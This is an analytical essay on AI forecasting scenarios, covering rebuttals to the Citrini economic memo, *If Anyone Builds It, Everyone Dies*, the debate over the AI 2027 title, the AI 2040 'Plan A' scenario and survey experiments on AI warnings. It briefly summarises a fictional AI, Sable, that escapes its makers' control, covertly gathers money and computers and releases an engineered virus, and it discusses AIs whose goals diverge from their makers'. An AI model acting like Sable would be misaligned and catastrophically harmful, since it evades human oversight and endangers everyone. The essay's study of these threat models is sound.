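Within days of the memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Flight first noted that job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were up 11% on the year before. He also noted that a survey analysed by the St. Louis Fed found daily use of generative AI at work "unexpectedly stable", that Americans were starting more new businesses, and that data centres were creating construction jobs.

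These figures show that the collapse had not begun in February 2026, which is consistent with the memo. The memo states that the feedback loops haven't started, and in its scenario job advertisements for software, finance and consulting fall sharply only in November and December. The figures do count against its claim that a first wave of layoffs was already under way in early 2026. They are also a reason to doubt that the scenario could unfold so quickly, since the trend in hiring would have to reverse within months.

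Flight's better argument was that Citrini had wrongly assumed the economy would adopt AI as fast as AI could improve itself. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly as costs fall, and then slowly again as the most useful applications run out. The memo mocks professors who keep fitting such curves to AI's abilities, but this doesn't answer Flight, because AI could keep improving rapidly while companies take years to reorganise around it.

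He also thought the cost of computing would slow AI's replacement of office workers. Replacing them on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Once AI cost more than a person for a given task, employers would keep the person.

How strong this brake is depends on which of the memo's examples is more realistic. In one, an agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. Her salary is $15,000 a month, so the price of AI could rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper option. In the other, a company that was spending $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI moves to $70 million and $20 million:

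| | Staff | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 million | $5 million | $105 million |
| After | $70 million | $20 million | $90 million |
| Before, if AI cost twice as much | $100 million | $10 million | $110 million |
| After, if AI cost twice as much | $70 million | $40 million | $110 million |

Here, doubling the price of AI wipes out the whole saving. The memo calls the spiral a loop with "no natural brake", but by its own arithmetic a price rise would act as one. However, the memo assumes that AI keeps getting cheaper.

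### Would spending really collapse?

Most economists who replied focused more on demand, meaning how much people and companies want to buy, than on the speed of adoption. If AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, either prices fall and customers have more to spend on other things, or profits rise and shareholders spend or invest them. Flight argued that total demand would collapse only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing.

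Paul Krugman made a similar case in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He accepted that AI could destroy particular industries quickly, as streaming destroyed video rental, but could think of no case where this had caused a general economic crisis. He pointed out that the 1990s technology boom caused a recession only when it ended. He allowed an exception if the people and companies that lose out carry a lot of debt, because they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he saw no evidence of this.

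Krugman's exception closely matches the second half of the memo, which is about loans to software companies and a $13 trillion mortgage market. He also wrote that the memo didn't stress how AI could replace workers, although layoffs drive the whole spiral it describes. Both sides think debt could turn a painful adjustment into a crisis, so they disagree mainly about whether the likely losers owe enough for that to happen. The memo describes how such a crisis would spread, but gives little evidence that well-paid office workers are close to the point where losing their jobs would make them miss mortgage payments.

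One of the memo's key figures is also hard to reproduce. The memo claims that losing 2% of white-collar jobs would cut discretionary spending (what people buy beyond necessities) by 3% to 4%. It also says that white-collar workers do about 75% of this spending, so an average 2% of them would do 1.5% of it. Even if they stopped entirely, the drop would be at most half of what the memo claims. The rest would have to come from unusually high earners losing their jobs, or from people who still have jobs but save out of fear. The memo describes both, and says that the top 10% of earners do more than half of all consumer spending. Its figure would be possible if nearly all the lost jobs were theirs, but the memo doesn't say how many would be, or how much frightened workers would save.

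The defenders have a better case on wages. The investor Paul Kedrosky raised the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's term for the decades around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated, as Friedrich Engels had noticed. Allen thinks that Britain and America have been in another pause since the early 1970s, and analysts at the Bank of America Institute wrote in February that recent productivity gains had been going to profits. This supports the memo's claim that growth can bypass workers for a long time, but not the crash it describes, since the British economy kept growing through the original pause.

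The two sides also disagreed about whether new jobs would replace the old ones. Flight cited John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week. Productivity did rise, but people wanted more things and kept working to pay for them. The memo accepts that new jobs have replaced old ones for two centuries, but argues that those jobs all needed a human, whereas AI is also getting better at whatever laid-off workers would do next. Keynes's mistake doesn't settle this, because endless wants create jobs only if people are still needed to satisfy them. Flight's list of work that AI handles badly (physical tasks, personal relationships, supervision, anything with legal liability) is more relevant, and the memo agrees that construction and healthcare hiring would hold up for a while.

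A reader of a forum post about the memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, asked why the Federal Reserve couldn't fix the shortfall in spending by creating money and handing it out. The memo makes a fair point that cutting interest rates wouldn't help, because high rates aren't what is putting people out of work, but payments to households would restore spending directly. In the story, politicians discuss such payments, funded partly by a tax on AI computing, but can't agree, so the crisis depends on political failure as well as technological success.

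### The Martians of 1938

Krugman took his title from Orson Welles's radio play of 30 October 1938, which presented H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* as live news of a Martian invasion. In Krugman's account, thousands of Americans panicked because the Depression and the approach of war had already put them on edge. He thought investors in February 2026 were in a similar state because of Trump's tariffs and the risk of a war with Iran. This would explain how a text with no new facts could move prices.

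But some historians think the panic of 1938 was mostly a myth. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, had exaggerated scattered anecdotes into a panic. A ratings company that telephoned 5,000 households on the night of the broadcast found only about 2% of them listening to Welles. Some listeners were frightened, but they did not flee in large numbers.

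If they are right, the comparison still works, though not quite as Krugman meant it. In both cases, the day's events had many causes, and the press attributed them mostly to the most entertaining one. But share prices are recorded, and the record shows that DoorDash and American Express did fall sharply that Monday.

In *How Dangerous Is This Market?*, Herb Greenberg drew a simpler conclusion from the reaction, that investors had "zero conviction" about what would happen next. Investors who are unsure what a company will be worth in five years are easily persuaded to buy or sell.

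### The memo's first dates

Most of the memo's early milestones fall in the last three months of 2026:

- The S&P 500 gets close to 8,000 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index passes 30,000 by October.
- ServiceNow reports slower growth in October and cuts 15% of its staff.
- American job openings drop below 5.5 million in October, 15% lower than a year earlier.
- AI agents can plan and book a whole trip more cheaply than any travel site by the end of the year.

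Some of these are better tests than others. A record stock market in October would fit both the memo and the views of nearly everyone who disagrees with it. The same is true of spending on data centres. In the memo, the biggest technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, and Citrini's own estimate for 2026, $650 billion to $700 billion, already comes to about $160 billion to $175 billion a quarter. The job figures are a much better test, especially the number of advertisements for software engineers, which was rising when the memo came out. Even a fall in that number would need a closer look, because an ordinary recession would also reduce hiring.

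Within weeks of the Citrini scenario's publication, people were betting on whether it would happen, although it was not presented as a forecast. Prediction markets count it as having happened if at least three of five conditions hold before July 2028, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500, neither of which has to be caused by AI.

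Since the memo, Citrini has not acted as if it expects imminent ruin. In the following weeks it kept recommending suppliers of optical parts for data centres, and in late April it wrote about companies that make equipment for the power grid. This fits the memo's story, in which the businesses that build AI keep doing well while much of the economy suffers. In April Citrini also said that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats, though "only *semi*-credible ones".

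### Why markets move first

A scenario can make a share price fall sharply even if no investor thinks it is likely. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if AI doesn't affect its business and $40 if AI ruins it. An investor who thinks the chance of ruin is 5% should pay $97. If a memo raises that estimate to 15%, the investor should pay $91, about 6% less, while still thinking the company will probably be fine. DoorDash's loss was close to that. Citrini had made the same point about software companies eleven days before the memo, writing that "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them".

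Investors can also act alone. Someone alarmed by the memo can sell shares without persuading anybody, and buy them back the next day if the alarm seems unwarranted. The memo named companies, so worried readers knew what to sell. Its dates probably helped too, since the first were only months away, but this is harder to show. Van Geelen had warned on a podcast in April 2025 that a "sword of Damocles" hung over white-collar workers, without any comparable effect on the market. But besides dates, the memo had a plot and a much larger audience, and it reached investors who were already nervous about AI.

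A legislature needs a majority to agree that there is a problem and then on a remedy. A tax on AI computing would immediately cost identifiable companies money, and they would lobby against it, while most of the workers it might help in 2028 don't yet know that they would benefit. A law is also much harder to undo than a trade. A rise in the chance of disaster from 5% to 15% is enough reason for an investor to trade, but a politician who proposes a new tax because of it has to defend that tax if the disaster doesn't come, which is 85% likely.

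This caution does harm if the danger is real, as Congress finds out in the memo. But a fast reaction isn't necessarily well informed. The investors who sold on Monday had no more evidence about 2028 than they'd had on Friday, and a legislature that acted as quickly would have been basing law on a fictional scenario.

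## Scenarios that do not predict a date

A story about AI can be concrete without predicting a year. In September 2025, five months after AI 2027 came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about what they think superintelligence would do, whenever it arrives. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team again put a year in a title, this time as a goal rather than a prediction.

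### An outcome without a year

Yudkowsky founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky had been arguing the point for almost two decades, and Soares did about half the work of making his polarising, wordy style readable for the public.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. The middle of the book illustrates this with a story in which an invented company, Galvanic, trains an AI called Sable. Sable gets out of the company's control and quietly gathers money and computers. It later releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors depend more and more on AI, until Sable no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one possibility and don't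 expect real events to match it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend not predicting a year by arguing that the result of building superintelligence is easy to predict, while its date is hard. They compare this to an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can work out where each molecule will go, but anybody can predict that the ice will melt.

That works only if the outcome is as predictable as melting ice. Much of their case rests on the difference between knowing what somebody wants and wanting it too. A commenter on Scott Alexander's review of the book at Astral Codex Ten repeated Yudkowsky's example that evolution shaped people to leave as many surviving children as possible, and people know this, but very few plan their lives around it. An AI could likewise understand its makers perfectly and not care. The analogy shows that such a gap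 is possible, but not that it is nearly certain, because AI companies can deliberately test and retrain their systems, while evolution had no purpose.

The same commenter defended the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, telling a sceptic that his objection would rule out every arms control agreement. AI 2027's critics had spent much of their effort on doubling times. These readers of Yudkowsky and Soares had no date to attack, so they argued about whether the danger was real and what to do about it, which is probably the argument the two authors wanted.

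Without a year, the book is also open to the criticism that its prediction cannot be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called it the closest thing yet to a canonical case for AI doom, but titled their review "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The reviewers are not neutral, because they run Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments for AI. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) quoted the company's declaration that "full automation is inevitable".

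Yudkowsky and Soares will be wrong if someone builds a superintelligence and people survive, so "unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for their argument. But if they are right, nobody will be around to record the result, and until someone builds a superintelligence, the passage of time is not evidence against them. People can test parts of the argument sooner, such as whether training reliably gives an AI the goals its makers intended, but those results need a lot of interpretation. AI 2027, by contrast, predicted revenues and test scores for particular months, so anyone could start checking its predictions within the year.

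### Dates by implication

Anyone who asks for a treaty now must believe something about timing, because a danger that is certainly a century away doesn't call for one yet. The question of how much Yudkowsky believed about timing came up in December 2025, when he published a forum post called *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wanted readers to check his account of what Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had once thought. One target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked there. Her median date for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was 2050.

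Yudkowsky thought that saying "I don't know" was better than publishing a lot of wrong reasoning. He had told Cotra that her premises were false and that neither of them knew the date, but that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had implied a date. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028. The commenter read "a fair chance" as 50% and inferred a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone. He guessed that Cotra's median would have been about 2056.

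He thought it about 50% likely that an AI able to destroy humanity would arrive after 2037. If it did, he would judge Yudkowsky's implied forecast worse than Cotra's explicit one. This cutoff is a little hard on Yudkowsky, since the midpoint between the two forecasts, 2028 and 2056, is 2042.

The inference is loose, because a pessimist who bets on extinction has to be paid in advance, which makes the bet partly a loan, and people have other reasons for taking bets. Yudkowsky wrote the remark about kindergarten to pour "cold water" on excitement about ChatGPT, and he said in it that he could be wrong. Still, someone who expected AGI around 2060 would not have written it. Yudkowsky told people that the danger was probably near, but he gave no date, so his readers are still arguing about how near he meant.

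Words like "short" and "long" are a poor substitute for a number of years, partly because their meaning changes. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, observed in April 2025 that a "short" timeline used to mean decades, but that some people had come to consider even ten years "long".

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky could have avoided the problem by saying only that the flaws in Cotra's model would not be the reason if AGI came late. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thinks that when he calls someone's honest best estimate invalid, they may fairly ask in which direction it is off.

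Forecasters may also keep a date private for strategic reasons. One participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but asked listeners to keep quiet, because they feared that outsiders would conclude that AI was worth getting into but not that it was dangerous. Kokotajlo's critics made a similar complaint about AI 2027 and the race with China. But keeping a forecast private also means that it gives the public no warning and that outsiders can't correct it.

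### Was the year in the title a mistake?

Yudkowsky also wrote in that discussion that he had looked at the title "AI 2027" and shaken his head. He saw the title as "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet", for a short-term gain at the expense of more cooperative people. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect complaining to change anything.

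Kokotajlo was surprised. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, and Kokotajlo was fairly confident that they would have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained. Yudkowsky said his silence may have been an error. Kokotajlo first said the title hadn't been his top choice, then looked up the team's internal survey. His top choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like" and his second "Crunchtime 2027". Only his third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", left out the year, and in hindsight he thought it was the only one of the three that would have been better.

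Someone else pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of AI 2027 describe what superintelligence looks like, and that most of the text is about how and when powerful AI arrives. An undated title about what superintelligence looks like would have been safer, but it would not have matched most of the text.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thought the AI 2027 team's timelines were too aggressive but told them not to worry about the title. He argued that if AI has made enough progress by the end of 2027 that nobody still considers it a normal technology, people won't hold the year against the team, and that if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

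He is probably right about those two cases, but critics faulted the title before the end of 2027. Transformer put AI 2027 on its list of the year's worst takes in December 2025. It read the title as suggesting that AGI would exist by 2027 if trends continued, and contrasted this with Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines had been longer all along. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had responded to that statement with "bro what". The team therefore lost some credibility because of the title, and a later year might have prevented this because it would have been closer to their medians.

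Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone worked on the scenario's website, gave the best argument for stating a date. He said that someone who believes AGI is close should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and see the mistake if it doesn't happen. This is a reason to state a date prominently, but doing so doesn't require putting the most likely year in the title and leaving the medians to a launch post.

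A title without a year can mislead people too. Less than two weeks after AI 2027 came out, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". The paper described AI as important but manageable, rather like the internet. According to Transformer, people cited it as proof that AI was stupid and wouldn't do anything. Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that "normal" didn't mean "trivial". They later added that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, things would not be normal at all.

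### Several futures at once

Planners can also avoid choosing a year by writing several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, produced five for advanced AI, and the British government's set for 2030 also has five. If powerful AI arrives early in one scenario and late in another, the set as a whole does not depend on a single date being right.

Someone who uses the set still has to decide how likely each scenario is. Suppose a cheap policy works in four scenarios and fails disastrously in the fifth, where AI advances very quickly. An official who gives the fifth scenario a 1% chance might reasonably accept the policy, while one who gives it 40% should not. If the set gives no probabilities, officials will use their own, perhaps without noticing. The easiest assumption is that all five scenarios are equally likely, which would give each a 20% chance only because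 the set contains five.

### "AI 2040: Plan A"

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's launch post of 9 July 2026, calls the team's new scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario describes what the team thinks should happen, though they also consider it plausible enough to aim for. Their earlier story, *AI 2027*, had the opposite label, and in a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they hoped that "what we depict does not come to pass!"

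Scott Alexander, who wrote a smaller part of Plan A than of AI 2027, explained the story's rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors decided that America would make only good choices. Everyone else behaves realistically and tries to thwart America when that is in their interest.

The plan depends on a deal between the United States and China that neither side can cheat on. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design or make them. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large datacentres, which the authors estimate would find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed sites where each country's inspectors can watch what the other is doing. The monitoring technology isn't ready, but the authors think it could be within a year or two.

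From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they pause the increases when AIs match the best human minds. Billions of copies of these AIs then research how to make a superintelligence safe, in datacentres built to prevent their escape.

The authors want a slow pace, but Alexander gave several reasons against going too slowly:

- Treaties break down. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
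- One side could use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI in secret. The authors calculate that this would take somewhat more than a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't find them all.

These limits point to a decade or two, and 2040 is just one year in that range. Alexander wrote that superintelligence arrives that year "just for narrative flow". By then in the scenario, AIs that people have good reason to trust control the nuclear weapons and can stop anyone from breaking the peace, so delay is much less dangerous. He would let those AIs take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure that superintelligence was safe. His other dates are loose as well. He allows about ten years for the safety research after the pause, but only about five years separate the middle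 of the 2030s from the handover.

### The forecasts inside the recommendation

The label "recommendation" covers only part of AI 2040. Its dates make several kinds of claim:

| Date | Event | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Superintelligence, if the American and Chinese governments don't act | forecast |
| Early 2030s | Both countries start raising a shared limit on AI ability | recommendation |
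| 2033 | Every American gets a yearly dividend of $25,000 | recommendation that relies on a growth forecast |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million | forecast of what follows if the plan works |
| Around 2040 | Trusted AIs take control of nuclear weapons | recommendation, if the safety research succeeds |
| 2040 | Superintelligence | earliest acceptable date, chosen partly for the story |

The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, doubling every four months. It is tied to the production of computing power and adjusted for falling prices, but it is still an extraordinary economic forecast. Nobody can check it unless governments adopt the plan.

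The forecast for 2030 matters more, because the plan needs enough time before then to work. In the story, presidential candidates are still trying out ideas about AI during their campaign, and the deal with China comes in the late 2020s. By November 2026, the same team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. On that forecast, a president who took office in January 2029 might be too late. Even a date presented as a goal depends on good forecasts, since the goal is useful only if it can still be reached.

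China's agreement is also a forecast. The authors think China would accept because it shares some American worries and because it is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. But America's lead gives many Americans an equally good reason to refuse a tie. The scenario avoids this objection by assuming that the US government is wise.

One admiring reader of the launch post made the related objection that the authors assumed American leaders would accept the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, including the idea that AI policy and China policy can't be separated. Most politicians, he wrote, see the two as unrelated. He also asked why the government in the story doesn't simply take over the AI companies, since it has legal powers it could use, many voters dislike the companies, and the simplest proposal often wins in a campaign. He doubted that a government convinced of the danger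 would leave superintelligence in private hands.

The authors could answer that nationalisation is a bad idea and that the America in their story makes only good choices, but this wouldn't help anyone trying to get the plan through a real election. Kokotajlo seems to accept the difficulty. He told Axios that a good plan is worth recommending "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

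None of these readers mistook 2040 for a forecast. Axios introduced the text as a "prescription", Alexander called it a wish list, and the reader who raised nationalisation questioned whether the politics were believable, not whether the date was right. The clearer label therefore worked for a journalist, a supporter and a critic, but all three had read more than the title. Someone who sees only "AI 2040" next to "AI 2027" could still conclude that the team moved its prediction by 13 years.

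### Testing policies with a story

The AI Futures Project makes a more general argument for writing this way, which it calls "scenario scrutiny". It says people who propose an AI policy should test it step by step against a concrete future to see whether it still works.

AI 2040 reveals a problem that is hard to see from the words "verified slowdown" alone. A policy paper might have stopped once America and China could inspect each other's chips, but AI 2040 goes on to describe how the chips make both economies grow very fast. If America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's is multiplied by 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25 every year. After ten years the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, and the balance that made the deal possible is gone. AI 2040 therefore adds a second agreement, which confines the fastest growth to special zones that all sides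 monitor.

The method's main weakness is that whoever writes the story also decides what goes wrong in it. The reader who asked about nationalisation found a gap by taking the story seriously and asking what a politician would do next. That counts in favour of scenario scrutiny, but it also suggests that a policy's opponents should write the test. A policy can also pass in one future and fail in another, and the conjunction rule guarantees that any single detailed future is very unlikely. Testing a policy against several futures would help, but it would take much more work, since AI 2040 alone took its team most of a year.

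In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposed a more demanding use for Plan A. When a politician suggests banning datacentres or retraining workers, he wants people to ask whether the politician has any idea where AI development will end up, and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. The first question is fair, but the second compares a proposal that has to get through Congress with a plan that assumes Congress will cooperate. A retraining programme could easily be worse than Plan A and still be the best option available that year.

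### Comparing the audiences

A warning can reach a large public without giving a year. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives none, became a New York Times bestseller. The website for AI 2027, a dated scenario, drew almost a million visitors within weeks. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI cited the book and its publicity as some evidence that it could succeed at unfamiliar work.

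Those figures don't show what a date adds. Visiting a free website takes seconds, while a book costs money and takes hours to read, so visitor numbers and sales aren't directly comparable. Yudkowsky and Soares also had a publisher and a title at least as alarming as a predicted year.

AI 2040 is also a poor comparison, because it too has a year in its title. It came from a team that AI 2027 had already made famous, and Axios covered it on the first day. It offers a plan and a hopeful ending, whereas AI 2027 was a thriller, and it appeared 15 months later, when many more people were worried about AI. If it attracts fewer readers than AI 2027, the cause could be the happier plot, the length or the lack of novelty. Testing the effect of the year would require giving randomly chosen readers the same story with different dates or no date.

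## Survey experiments on AI dates and warnings

In March 2024, a year before AI 2027 came out, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave American adults a short text about AI and jobs, and varied the year in it. Other researchers have tested political speeches, headlines about extinction, and estimates of people's own chances of losing their jobs. These texts often changed how worried people were, but had less effect on which policies they wanted.

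### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 people into four groups. Three groups each read that "transformative AI" would threaten jobs by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth got no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text described experts predicting that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. They also rated how worried they were and how much they supported policies such as retraining, limits on automation, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

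Shorter timelines, such as 2026, generally did not increase concern, according to the paper's abstract, published in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The university's article is inconsistent about this. Near the top, it reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but further down it reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised this worry. Together, the three dated texts raised concern about technological unemployment, though UC Merced called the increase modest, and they had no effect on policy preferences.

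The results don't show that a distant date frightens people more than a near one. If the four groups were about equal, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error for comparing two groups was roughly 0.11 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and researchers usually call a shift of 0.2 small.) To use invented numbers, the reported pattern would appear if the 2026 and 2030 texts each raised worry by 0.09 standard deviations and the 2060 text raised it by 0.13. Only the 2060 text would have a statistically significant effect on its own, because only 0.13 is larger than the margin. The three texts pooled would also have a significant effect, since a bigger group has a smaller margin. But the difference between the 2060 and 2026 texts would be only 0.04, which could easily be chance.

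The experiment is consistent with the date making no difference, or with a near date adding a little worry, but too little for groups of this size to detect. It counts against the idea that naming an early year makes a warning much stronger.

Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 may have worried people more because it seemed more credible. In March 2024, a 2026 date left less than three years for AI to replace teachers and nurses, and many people would not have believed it. Participants' own estimates of when jobs would disappear changed little, which fits this explanation. But Menon and Zhang acknowledged that their design did not test the credibility of expert forecasts. The explanation also leaves unclear why 2060 would worry someone who was 35 at the time, since they would be 71 by then and probably retired.

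If people didn't believe the early date, the experiment measures the effect of announcing that AI is near, but not what people would do if they were convinced of it. That effect still matters to scenario writers. AI 2027 came out 23 months before its superhuman coder was due, so its readers had to accept a wait about as short as the one in the 2026 text.

### Headlines about extinction

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

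Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group's headlines were about AI as an existential threat, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. In the first study, participants rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Participants in the third study gave all three ratings.

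The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

| Study | What people rated about present harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's ability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
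| 2 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | AI's ability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's ability to cause them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

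Only one of the seven effects is negative. It is the best evidence for the critics, since it falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold even after the adjustment. But the third study measured the same thing with more people and found a small effect in the other direction. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a drop as big as the second study's. Participants in the second study rated one randomly chosen harm, while those in the third rated them all, so I would trust the third study more on this point.

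The experiments are less informative about whether discussion of long-term risks distracts from present ones in politics. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks. Job losses, misinformation and bias stayed at the top even among people who had just read about extinction, but these rankings reflect the priorities of the public, not those of editors or legislators. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

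### A warning from a politician

The largest of these experiments used political speeches. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The researchers registered their plan in advance, but the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Participants read either no statement or one of three short statements by an invented politician, none of which gave a date. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and growing profits for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new and better jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced one combined the two.

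In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. The statements changed these shares by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
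| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

In Battiston and colleagues' survey, the warning raised demand for intervention on a general yes-or-no question, which seems to conflict with Menon and Zhang's result. The pattern was much less clear in answers to the survey's questions about particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The warning's content can't explain that, but merely thinking about AI might. The exception was taxing robots, which people who had read the pessimistic statement supported more than those who had read the optimistic one.

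The pessimistic statement also included a promise of action, whereas Menon and Zhang's texts contained only a prediction. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so some may have been repeating a politician's view they had just studied.

The main effect of the warning was less consistent across the three countries than Battiston and colleagues suggest when they describe their findings as similar. The warning raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, where the increase could be chance.

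According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce willingness to sign a petition, but the warning had no detectable effect, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.3. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org, but only 320 people, fewer than 3%, did so when they got the link at the end of the survey.

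About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in policy views between the warned group and the control group. That comparison has a margin of error of roughly five points, so the original 6.7-point effect would probably have shown up if it had lasted in full, but half of it could have gone undetected. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the two surveys, and either could have overwhelmed the effect of a three-paragraph speech.

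### The campaigners' case for everyday harms

Some campaigners have concluded that talking about extinction is a mistake. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find little in a story about the end of humanity that connects with their own lives. It recommends that communicators emphasise concrete harms closer to home.

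They come from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Their campaigning experience gives them practical knowledge that most academics lack, but they are also recommending the kind of work they do.

In Hoes and Gilardi's study, participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. However, they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, even though existential harms include threats to humanity's survival. Either they did not take the catastrophes literally or a ten-point scale could not show how much worse extinction would be. Both possibilities fit part of the campaigners' argument, that people find it hard to think about extinction.

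The evidence that concern leads to action is weaker. Battiston and colleagues tested a pessimistic speech about jobs and wages, the sort of harm that Trippenbach and colleagues prefer, and it did not make people noticeably more willing to sign a petition. Warnings about everyday dangers may still mobilise people better than warnings about extinction, but showing that would take an experiment that gives people who hear either warning the same opportunity to act.

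### Telling workers about their own jobs

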